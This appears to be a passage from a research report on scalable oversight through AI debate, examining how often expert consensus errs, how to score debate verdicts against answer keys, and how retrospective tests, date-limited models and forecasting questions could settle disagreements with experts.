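An oversight method that works above expert level must sometimes contradict the experts and be right. This is harder when the experts are rarely wrong. A judge who disagrees with them has a fair chance of being right if they are wrong about one claim in five, but if they are wrong about only one in fifty, most disagreements will be the judge's mistakes unless the judge is very accurate.

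Philosophers have long argued about how far to trust what scientists agree on, and medical researchers have counted how often trials overturn treatments already in use. Their work helps show where experts are likely to be wrong, though neither group set out to measure the error rate of an answer key.

### Successful theories that were false

Scientific realists argue that our best theories are at least approximately true, because their accurate predictions would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981) challenged this argument in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* with a list of theories that had worked well before scientists abandoned them. For example, nineteenth-century physicists explained light as a wave in the ether, a substance that supposedly filled space. Augustin-Jean Fresnel's version of this theory implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre.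 Experiments confirmed the spot, but physicists no longer believe in the ether.

Some realists reply that their argument covers only mature sciences. Laudan pointed out that physics is as mature as any science, and that geology was successful from about 1920 to 1960 even though geologists denied that continents move sideways.

Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose objects we have given up. We could not infer from even an accurate count how many of today's theories are false. In *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (2005), Saatsi uses a company board to illustrate one reason, which the philosopher Marc Lange had raised. A ten-member board may have changed 240 times in ten years because one seat kept changing hands while the other nine members stayed throughout. A long list of discarded theories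 could likewise come from a few unsettled fields.

Another objection concerns base rates, meaning how common something is. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain it with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 test positive, but only one of them is ill, because the disease is so rare. Similarly, if most theories proposed in the past were false, many of those that made successful predictions could have been false too, even if predictive success is a good sign of truth.

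Saatsi defends Laudan against both objections. Laudan only had to show that success is an unreliable sign of truth, which doesn't require a forecast of how many theories scientists will replace. And nobody can say which failed theories belong in the base-rate calculation, or whether it should include every bad idea in every journal. This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves us without an error rate. Laudan's examples show that a whole field can be wrong about something fundamental while its predictions succeed. We can learn much less from them about narrow claims, such as how long droplets from talking stay in the air.

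### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which is safe only if they have thought of all the serious ones. *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (Stanford, 2015) argues that scientists have repeatedly missed serious alternatives and that today's scientists probably are too. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) recounts one of Stanford's main cases, Darwin's view of inheritance. Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused the matching features in their offspring, and didn't consider that inherited material might cause both.

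Some philosophers reply that the research community is now so much larger and better connected that it can find alternatives an individual would miss. Stanford thinks the community has become more conservative, because scientists depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and grants. In one experiment that Stanford cites, reviewers gave invented studies higher ratings when the studies supported conventional treatments, even though the evidence was equally strong.

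Ruhmkorff's own, more damaging objection is that Stanford's cases are all theories that scientists later replaced. If scientists are better at comparing theories than at inventing them, we would expect nearly every replaced theory to have lost to one that nobody had thought of when the old one was accepted. The cases therefore can't show how often an accepted theory has a rival that nobody has thought of. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are without ever being able to confirm that a place has none.

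Even so, Stanford's argument points to a limit on the usual debate experiment, in which researchers write both answers in advance. If specialists have only ever considered seven or ten days of the antibiotic, and the researchers take their options from the specialists, nobody will argue for five days and the judge can't choose it. Debaters who pick their own answers could propose five days, but the researchers would then have to score an answer that no expert had offered.

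### When agreement is good evidence

Miller proposes in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that we trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Other possible explanations include luck, shared bias and misleading evidence. Researchers may also stage an agreement. In 1956, leading geneticists presented a united front in a US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, although they disagreed about which doses were safe. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

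Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions all hold: the researchers share standards of evidence and basic concepts, several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and the group is socially diverse. On this view, a recommendation of seven days of the antibiotic would deserve more trust if trials, laboratory work and hospital records all supported it than if every guideline had copied the same old textbook.

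These conditions are hard to apply. Miller accepts that they are matters of degree, and an outsider would need considerable expertise to tell whether two lines of evidence are independent. Even a diverse group with high standards can, by bad luck, have misleading evidence.

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a test based only on agreement among scientists, without assessing the evidence itself. Under this test, a claim will last if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a fact. According to Vickers, no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. One claim that meets it is that smoking causes cancer. The wording helps this claim last, because researchers can revise their account of how smoking causes cancer and still keep the claim.

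Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, objects that the diversity requirement is vague and that laypeople would struggle to find out whether scientists had reached 95% agreement. The vagueness also affects which historical cases count. Nineteenth-century physicists agreed on claims that turned out to be false, but Vickers excludes them because they were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. In *Don’t we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies that the criteria are sufficient rather than necessary, so they can be as strict as Vickers likes.

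That reply is consistent, but it makes the perfect record less impressive. If few scientific communities were diverse enough until recently, most of the claims that pass have had only a few decades to be proven wrong.

Laudan and Vickers can both be right, because Laudan's examples are deep theories and Vickers's are carefully worded facts. Claims that pass Vickers's test would make an excellent answer key, but there would be almost nothing in them for debate to correct. Improvements on expert judgment will have to come mainly on questions where experts' agreement is weaker or rests on less evidence.

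### How often trials overturn medical practices

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers have counted how often experts are wrong. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017 for medical reversals. These are established practices that a randomised trial finds no better than an older or lesser standard of care. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

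| | Three general journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 396 | 64 |
| As a share of all articles | 5.6% of 7,036 | 1.1% of 5,592 |
| As a share of all randomised trials | 13.1% of 3,017 | 4.2% of 1,542 |
| As a share of trials of established practices | 24.1% of 1,644 | 12.9% of 495 |

The same 396 reversals can look like an error rate of 6% or 24%, depending on the denominator. The bottom row is the most informative, because most of the articles didn't report a trial of a medical practice, and a trial of a new treatment can't reverse an established one. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) found a higher rate in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it and 138 reaffirmed it.

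The share of all medical practices that don't work, which none of these figures measures, is probably lower than 24%. Researchers are more likely to run an expensive trial on a treatment they already doubt, and a leading journal may be more likely to publish a surprising result. Practices that nobody questions are mostly missing from the figures.

The trials can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 415 candidate reversals and dropped 19 because systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, contradicted them. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396 and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals would cut the rate from 24.1% to 12.7%.

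A reversed practice is also different from a refuted consensus, though some reversals come close. When a pregnant woman's waters broke early but at 34 weeks or later, professional bodies in the United States and Britain supported delivering the baby immediately. A trial then found that waiting did not cause significantly more infections in newborns, and that babies delivered immediately had more trouble breathing.

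In other cases, there was little consensus to refute. Before a trial in Ghana found that vitamin A supplements did not reduce newborn deaths, one international group had supported giving them to young infants, but the World Health Organization considered the evidence insufficient. The list also includes wearable activity trackers for weight loss, which were popular with the public. Doctors and patients can adopt something because it is available and seems sensible, without most experts believing it works.

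A reversal doesn't always show that the opposite claim is true. One trial offered annual mammograms to women from about the age of 40. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in that group, but the result was compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the benefit wasn't statistically significant. The trial doesn't justify marking "screening from age 40 prevents deaths from breast cancer" as false in an answer key.

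### Only the disagreements matter

We can work out what debate needs to do to beat an answer key without knowing the experts' exact error rate. On a true-or-false claim, if the debate verdict and the key agree, they are both right or both wrong, so neither gains. If they disagree, exactly one is right, so debate is more accurate than the key if it is right in more than half of the disagreements.

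Let b be the share of claims on which both are right. Let r be the share on which debate departs from the key and is right, and w the share on which it departs and is wrong. Debate's true accuracy is then b + r, and the key's is b + w. Subtracting one from the other gives:

debate's true accuracy − key's accuracy = r − w

Debate therefore improves on the key only if more than half of its departures are right. We can't tell from the agreement score whether they are, because the score depends only on the total number of departures, r + w.

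The score can still rule out some possibilities. Judges in the COVID-19 debates, who were members of the public and had not seen the key, agreed with it 70.1% of the time and departed from it in the other 29.9% of debates. To be more accurate than the key, they would have had to be right in more than half of those departures, which is possible only if at least 15% of the debates were about mislabelled claims. If the true figure was 5%, the judges were at least 19.9 percentage points less accurate than the key, even if they caught every error in it. Judges can therefore agree with experts more often after a debate and still be much less accurate than the experts.

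When a question has more than two possible answers, debate and the key can disagree and both be wrong. For example, the debate verdict might be seven days of the antibiotic and the key's answer ten, when five are enough. These cases also cancel out.

### Catching most errors can still make things worse

Suppose experts have judged 1,000 claims and are wrong about 20 of them. Debate catches 16 of the 20 errors, which would be impressive, but it also wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 claims the experts got right, which is 49 claims.

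| | Debate agrees with experts | Debate departs from experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts right | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Experts wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Debate is right on 947 claims, the 931 in the top row and the 16 errors it caught. Replacing the experts' answers with debate's would therefore lower accuracy from 98.0% to 94.7%. Only 16 of debate's 65 departures from the experts, about a quarter, are right. As with the rare disease, there are so many more chances for a false alarm that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real discoveries.

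To break even, debate could wrongly overturn no more than 16 of the 980 correct claims, or about 1.6%. More generally, if experts are wrong on a share e of claims and debate catches a share c of their errors, the highest false-overturn rate at which debate does no harm is:

f = ce / (1 − e)

In the next table, only the experts' error rate varies. Debate catches 80% of their errors and wrongly overturns 5% of their correct claims in every case.

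| Experts wrong on | Share of departures that are right | Change in accuracy | Break-even false-overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of claims | 24.6% | −3.3 points | 1.6% |
| 5% | 45.7% | −0.8 points | 4.2% |
| 10% | 64.0% | +3.5 points | 8.9% |
| 20% | 80.0% | +12.0 points | 20.0% |

The same debate does harm on well-established claims and much good where experts are often wrong. The established practices that researchers chose to test in trials may be closer to the bottom row, while a claim like "smoking causes cancer" belongs far above the top row. In practice, debate's own error rates would vary too. Judges might rarely overturn a well-supported claim because its defender has so much evidence, or they might miss most expert errors because they share the experts' assumptions.

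An overseer could also treat the expert answer as the default and depart from it only when the judge is very confident. That would reduce the false alarms, but debate would catch fewer errors. It would help only if the judge's confidence reliably indicated accuracy, but in Carro and colleagues' study of little-known technologies, a quarter of even the most confident judgments after a debate were wrong.

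Another option is to use debate's departures from expert consensus to choose which claims to re-examine, which could work very well even if debate is too unreliable to overrule the experts. Magnus and Callender point out that a test with many false alarms can still save money, because doctors can reserve a better but more expensive test for the 51 people who test positive. In the example with 1,000 claims, researchers who re-examined only debate's 65 departures would find 16 expert errors, about one for every four claims they checked, compared with one in fifty if they checked claims at random.

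### Testing a test that may beat its standard

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assess a new diagnostic test. They normally compare it with a reference standard, the best test already in use, so a better test is marked wrong for every patient that only it diagnoses correctly. A debate judge scored against expert consensus likewise loses a point for catching an expert error.

In *When should a new test become the current reference standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) recommended concentrating on the patients for whom the new test and the reference standard disagree, and settling those cases with a third test, which they called an umpire. The umpire could be what happens to the patient later, or whether the patient responds to treatment. It doesn't have to be perfect, but it must be fair, meaning that it doesn't favour either test.

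The debate example shows why an imperfect umpire is good enough. Suppose an umpire examines the 65 departures and is right 80% of the time, whichever side is correct. It will back debate in about 13 of the 16 cases where debate is right and mistakenly back it in about 10 of the 49 where debate is wrong. The total of 23 is more than the true 16 but still well under half of 65. The umpire's errors move the result towards an even split without changing which side is favoured more often. If researchers know the umpire's accuracy, they can recover the true share of departures where debate is right, using the same formula that converts an agreement score into true accuracy.

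Biased judges can change whether debate or the experts appear more accurate. Suppose now that debate departs from the experts only 20 times and is right in 16 of those cases. The researchers ask a second panel of specialists to settle the disagreements, but the panel learned from the same textbooks and makes the same mistakes as the first. It rejects all 20 departures, so the study reports that debate was wrong every time, including the 16 cases it got right.

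Some claims are easier to check impartially than others. Magnus and Callender note that people with the disease in their example eventually develop symptoms, which show whether the test was right, but a true theory produces no such later sign that it is true. The claim that five days of an antibiotic are enough is more like the disease case, because we can observe whether patients who stop on day five relapse more often than those who continue.

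Settling the disagreements gives only the difference in accuracy between debate and the experts. It would not reveal the four errors they share in the first example, which are among the 935 claims on which they agree. To learn how often debate is right overall, researchers would also have to check a sample of those claims.

### Too few mistakes to learn from

Even if we had a perfect way to tell when experts are wrong, the existing studies contain too few expert errors to measure how well debate catches them. If 5% of the labels in the COVID-19 study were wrong, its 121 claims would include about six mislabelled ones. If judges got five of those six right, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

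The study's 448 debates don't solve the problem, because they average between three and four per claim, and debates about the same claim depend on much of the same evidence. More debates would give a better estimate of how judges handle those six claims, but not of how they would handle other expert errors.

To measure a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 points, researchers would need roughly 60 expert errors. That means checking about 1,200 claims if experts are wrong on 5% of them, or about 3,000 if they are wrong on 2%. Researchers could save effort by collecting claims that experts are known to have got wrong, but such a collection would greatly exaggerate how often experts are wrong. If half the claims were expert errors, the debate in the first example would raise accuracy from 50% to 87.5%, even though it lowered accuracy when experts were wrong on only 2% of claims.

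## Can a test be built from cases where the consensus was overturned?

Researchers can find dozens of expert errors in the past. A researcher could choose a date, give two debaters only the evidence that existed by then, and see whether judges reach the answer that experts later accepted. Judges who reached it on a question that most experts still had wrong at that date would have done what scalable oversight requires.

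The retrospective test has been proposed, but no published debate study appears to have tried it. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both scored verdicts against currently accepted answers. Researchers in other fields have results on one part of the test, which is whether an AI model can be prevented from using information about later events.

### Building the test

The researchers would begin by fixing a date, such as 30 April 2020, and ruling out everything that appeared after it.

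Next they would need a list of what experts believed on that date. Drawing a random sample of checkable positions from a document of the time, such as a clinical guideline or a textbook, would be safer than writing the list from memory, because people remember the positions that collapsed dramatically. They should draw the sample before looking up what became of any position. It would then include positions that survived, which they need to count debate's false alarms.

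A guideline shows what its writers recommended, which may not be what most specialists thought. For each position, the researchers would look for the same view in other countries' guidelines, in textbooks and, if one exists, in a survey of specialists. They would also note who disagreed in print. A position held by only one agency doesn't count as an overturned consensus, even if it turned out to be wrong.

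Both debaters would search the same archive of documents from before the cutoff, and software would verify their quotations. Unlike the separate web pages in the COVID-19 study, a shared archive wouldn't depend on knowing the answers in advance, but someone would have to check which version of each document existed at the cutoff.

The judges would have to start out holding the old view, or they would have nothing to correct. A screening question like the one Carro and colleagues used could identify people who hold it. Each judge in the COVID-19 study completed 8.8 debates on average. At that rate, a test with 120 positions and ten verdicts on each would need about 140 judges.

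Finally, the researchers would score the verdicts against what is now established. They would report results for overturned and surviving positions separately, because expert errors would be far more common in the test than in the field.

The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely. If judges wrongly reject 6 out of 60 surviving positions, the true rate could be from about 5% to 20%. With 30 out of 300, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%, so a good test needs many more surviving positions than overturned ones.

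### How SARS-CoV-2 spreads

The debate over how SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, spreads between people is a good worked example because its documents are dated. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" and said that droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech were too heavy to hang in the air. The statement appears in *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline by the journal *Nature*.

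The next day, WHO gave a more careful account in a scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). It said that the virus spread mainly through droplets and contact, and that airborne spread might be possible during certain medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube.

The WHO cited matching guidance from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Early British guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, required droplet and contact precautions, with airborne precautions added for procedures that generate aerosols (fine airborne particles). But the WHO acknowledged that the American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. Those agencies may have agreed on the facts and simply been more cautious. Still, the documents are stronger evidence of the official position of major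 health bodies than of what most specialists believed.

Some scientists objected immediately. Lidia Morawska, an aerosol scientist in Brisbane, gathered dozens of colleagues, and in early April they met the WHO and its infection-control advisers by video. Morawska felt rebuffed. Mark Sobsey, a microbiologist on the advisory group, maintained that the early concerns were "largely unfounded" and lacked credible evidence. The journalist Dyani Lewis reported these events in *Nature* (*Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, 2022), and Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID is airborne?* summarises them.

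In July, 239 scientists from 32 countries wrote an open letter asking the WHO to revise its advice. The WHO replied that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage. But on 9 July it replaced its March brief with *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), in which it accepted that aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out". According to the radio station WHYY, the agency added that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain the outbreaks in those rooms.

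The WHO said in October 2020 that aerosol transmission did occur in such places, and in April 2021 that aerosols could stay in the air and travel more than a metre. In December 2021 it first used the word "airborne" for the virus's ordinary spread. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of the dispute, lists papers supporting airborne spread that had already appeared in the *Lancet* and the *British Medical Journal* by April 2021.

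### What the debaters could cite

One debater would argue that by 30 April 2020 the virus was already spreading to a significant extent through the air in ordinary indoor places. The other would argue that airborne spread mattered only around certain medical procedures. The archive would give them roughly this to work with:

| Against significant airborne spread | For significant airborne spread |
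|---|---|
| An analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. | In a laboratory experiment, the virus persisted in aerosol particles for up to three hours. |
| Air samples from some hospitals treating patients with symptoms contained no viral RNA (genetic material). | Studies had shown that speech releases aerosols, which can build up in stagnant rooms. |
| The three-hour experiment used a powerful machine that did not imitate a human cough. | There were reports of people catching the virus more than a metre from an infected person. |
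| Medical literature often gave about one metre as the area of risk from droplets. | A study of the 2002–03 SARS outbreak had concluded that a related virus probably spread through the air. |

The debater arguing for airborne spread could also cite *Airborne Transmission Route of COVID-19* (Setti, Passarini and colleagues, 2020), which argued on 23 April that keeping two metres apart might not be enough. The researchers would need to find the original papers behind the evidence Morawska's group presented, because later accounts of a meeting don't belong in the archive.

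Some of the best-known evidence would be too late to include. One analysis found that people were more than 18 times as likely to catch the virus indoors as outdoors, but it covered outbreaks recorded up to August 2020. Outbreaks at choir practices and in restaurants could be included only if someone had described them in print by the end of April.

The debate might well depend on what the Chinese figure means. Investigators reported no airborne transmission, but they may not have recognised it. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes aerosols as particles of up to 100 micrometres that mostly infect people at short range, whereas the WHO called anything larger than 5 to 10 micrometres a droplet. Both theories could explain how someone caught the virus while talking to a friend, and investigators who expected droplets would probably have blamed droplets. A lay judge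 could follow this objection without any later research, provided the debater could find a source from before the cutoff on how the particles behave.

### What would count as success?

On this item, a successful judge would start from the WHO's position and conclude that airborne spread was probably significant. The researchers should ask for probabilities, because a true-or-false verdict doesn't show useful progress. A judge who raises the probability of significant airborne spread from 10% to 40% still gives the wrong verdict, but the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.36.

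An answer key can safely call air a "significant" route, but it shouldn't require the judge to conclude that air was the main one, because the evidence for that stronger claim is less settled. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, call airborne transmission "a major mode" of spread and add that many scientists and doctors thought it the predominant one. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, early guidance was flawed because it didn't properly consider how far the virus also spread through the air. CATA, an alliance that campaigned on the issue, reads the full report as confirming that the airborne route is dominant, but notes that government witnesses varied in how far they accepted this. According to a scientific review released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025),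 nobody can separate the contribution of contaminated surfaces from that of other routes.

It is also unclear whether a careful person could have known in April 2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. Nogrady (2024) reports that Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's former chief scientist, thought the agency should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier on the evidence then available. Sobsey considered that evidence weak. If Sobsey is right, a careful judge might have stayed near 50%, and a confident verdict for airborne spread would have been partly luck. A single item can't distinguish good judgment from luck, but over many items a judge who is overconfident in dissenters will lose points where the consensus held up.

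### Hindsight

Famous reversals make dissenters look wiser than they usually are. Someone who always sided with dissenters would get the airborne item right, and would also have agreed with John Snow, who argued that cholera spreads through water, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed that handwashing saved women in childbirth. Jimenez and colleagues compare the resistance both men met to that over airborne spread.

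The test should include consensus positions that survived, chosen so that they drew about as much dissent from qualified people at the time as the overturned ones did. If every overturned position had professors arguing against it and the surviving ones had none, judges could score well just by checking whether any professors had opposed a position.

Hindsight can also affect the archive, because whoever assembles it knows which neglected papers turned out to be important and may look harder for them. Jimenez and colleagues' history is an obvious place to find such papers, but Morawska and other scientists who had challenged the WHO co-wrote it. It would be fairer to choose search terms from documents of the time and have someone who doesn't know the outcome run the search, though such a person would be hard to find for the airborne item.

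The final answer in such a test is a later consensus, which may also be wrong. Jimenez and colleagues trace the droplet view to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that airborne infection was very unlikely. Experts then considered it negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease until 1962, when tuberculosis was shown to spread through the air. A retrospective test built in 1950 would have marked a judge wrong for saying that it did. To reduce this risk, researchers could include only cases where new evidence of a different kind overturned the consensus, and save the verdicts so they can be rescored if the answer changes again.

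### Can a model ignore what it knows?

The airborne item illustrates the method well but would be a poor choice for a real test, because few people who lived through the pandemic could judge it as if it were still April 2020. Obscure medical practices would suit human judges better, since most people have never heard how the trials turned out. But AI models may have read about those trials, and telling them to forget doesn't work.

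In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what they could have known before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training data ended, and others afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between them.

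The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither could have seen, the two did about equally well.

Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. The instruction closed only 33% of the gap for politics, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is the hardest to suppress. If they're right, the spread of COVID-19 would probably be among the worst cases.

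Researchers also cannot rely on asking a model whether it knows an outcome. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that when GPT-5 answered as if it were a past date, the rate at which it claimed to know the facts fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Researchers could instead conceal the names, calling the virus "a new respiratory infection" and removing places and dates. This would take little effort and might work for an obscure treatment. It would probably fail for the pandemic, because a figure like 75,465 cases in China identifies it, and changing the figure would make the evidence fictional. To check a disguise, researchers could show a model the disguised claims without the evidence. If the model could pick out the overturned claims, it might have recognized them, although it might also have relied on good general knowledge.

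It is safer to use reversals that happened after the model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that developers' stated cutoff dates are not reliable enough, because a model may know about events from a few months later. It can't know about events after its release unless the developer later updates its system prompt. Researchers would also have to switch off web search.

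There may be enough cases. The reversals in the survey of three general medical journals average about 32 a year in total, so a model released two years ago would predate around 60 of them. GPT-4o, which argued both sides in the COVID-19 study, is old enough for such a test. But many of those reversals would not have overturned a consensus. The debaters would also always be at least a generation behind the best models.

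### Models that stop at a date

The most thorough way to keep later information out of a model is to train it from scratch on text from before a chosen date. Finance researchers build such models so that the share prices to be predicted aren't already in the training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) introduced twelve, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced versions that can chat.

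*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger series of models, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The version from the end of 2019 had no text about COVID-19 in its training data. It could have learned the droplet view from the same kind of writing doctors were reading, so in principle it would be an ideal judge for the airborne item.

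In practice it is probably too weak to judge debates. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the scores were 35.1% and 54.9%. In Carro and colleagues' study, even Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell to chance after it read a debate. If a date-limited judge did badly, we would therefore learn little about whether debate can correct experts.

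Length is another obstacle. Kelly and colleagues' models can take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Three rounds of 150 words from each debater would use 900 words, leaving only about 600 for the evidence.

Models with much earlier cutoffs have similar weaknesses. They include a Chinese model, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a Polish one, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), and two large English ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the English models, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1931. It matched a modern twin fairly closely on basic language and number tasks but did worse overall, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 only halved the difference. Given examples, it could write a few very simple computer programs, although its training text predates digital computers. This is weak evidence that such a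 model can use information that was not in its training data.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, and tests several historical models, including talkie, on events from 1700 onwards. For events before its own cutoff, talkie gave the right year and correct details 34.5% of the time, while TypewriterLM did so at most 6.2% of the time. Talkie could still be useful for a debate about continental drift, which most geologists rejected in 1930, but it would need to be given a lot of material from the archive.

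Even models trained on text from before a cutoff date can pick up later knowledge. Talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and could name laws he had signed. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library record that dated a series by its first year, which let later volumes into the training data. Under the more lenient scoring, the models they tested recognised less than 1% of events after their cutoffs. This is only partly reassuring, because the models also recalled little about their own era and so would be unlikely to show any later knowledge they had picked up.

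Teaching a historical model to converse can also let in modern ideas, since developers often use answers written by modern AI. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's practice answers to words from the historical passages, apart from a short list of common function words. They warn that modern values could still get in and would be hard to detect.

These models may improve quickly. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to scale, and Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Until then, researchers could pair a date-limited judge with modern debaters, but the debaters' training data would include which arguments eventually won. Researchers could avoid that problem by having an older model debate questions on which the consensus was overturned after its release, and they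 could run a first test now with human judges.

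## Can the correct answer come from outside expert opinion?

A retrospective test still takes its answers from experts, though later, better-informed ones. Researchers could instead wait for events to happen, run new experiments, use computer-checked proofs, or write texts whose facts they decide themselves. Each of these can settle a disagreement between a debate judge and the experts with evidence that depends on neither (independent adjudication).

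### Events that haven't happened yet

In a forecasting debate, two AIs argue over whether something will happen by a certain date, and the judge gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, researchers can compute the judge's Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses questions of this kind to train single models, including whether the March 2026 report on American consumer prices would show a rise of at least 4.0% over the year.

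Neither the debaters nor the judge can have seen the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet, so researchers can use the newest models. They have to avoid those models in a test built from past reversals of expert opinion.

A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with a forecast that ignores the content of the questions. If 10% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers "10%" every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. For a debate, the most useful comparisons are with the judge's forecast beforehand and with specialists' forecasts from the same day.

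Luck makes those comparisons slow. If the real chance of an event is p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Suppose the real chance is 60%. The specialists say 30%, and the debate leads the judge to 60%. The judge's score is better by 0.09 on average, but the specialists score better in the 40% of cases where the event doesn't happen. Researchers would need about 80 separate questions like this to have an 80% chance of detecting the judge's advantage. If the specialists said 50% instead, researchers would need about 750 questions.

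AI models now forecast well enough to make the exercise worthwhile. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared them with human experts over two quarters of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and suggested that the best models could be as good as the average user of such a site. A more recent post, cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), concluded that models had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the ForecastBench benchmark.

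This work has barely used debate. One prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has a model simulate a three-turn debate between two skilled opponents, analyse their arguments and give a percentage. The paper credits the idea to the debate experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues. But a single model writes both sides and the verdict, so there is no separate, less-informed judge and neither side gains from winning. No published study seems to have had two debaters argue before a separate judge and then waited for the event to settle the question.

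The wait for an outcome can be short for a price index and very long for a climate prediction. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) concerns forecasts about simulated worlds. These worlds could in principle produce outcomes on demand, but the outcomes would be facts only about the simulation.

The more serious limitation is that many public controversies concern what is already true, or what causes what. The question of whether masks reduce infection, for example, has no resolution date. Researchers can add one, but doing so may change the question. "Will the WHO call the virus airborne by the end of 2021?" would have resolved to yes, but a judge could have answered correctly by understanding the agency rather than the virus. Expert opinion would again be the answer key. Asking whether infections would fall in wards that installed better ventilation would come closer to testing the claim that the virus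 is airborne.

### Experiments whose results aren't out

Researchers can deliberately create future events by running trials. In the antibiotic example, they could hold the debate while a trial was running, with one side arguing that patients who stop on day five will relapse more often than those who continue. The correct answer would then depend on how many patients in each group relapsed, whatever the guideline recommended.

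Replications, which repeat a published study with new participants, offer many more results of this kind. Well-known examples are the projects by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015 and by Camerer and colleagues in 2016 and 2018. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Researchers could hold a debate on each finding before the replication team reports, and ask the judge for the probability that the replication will succeed.

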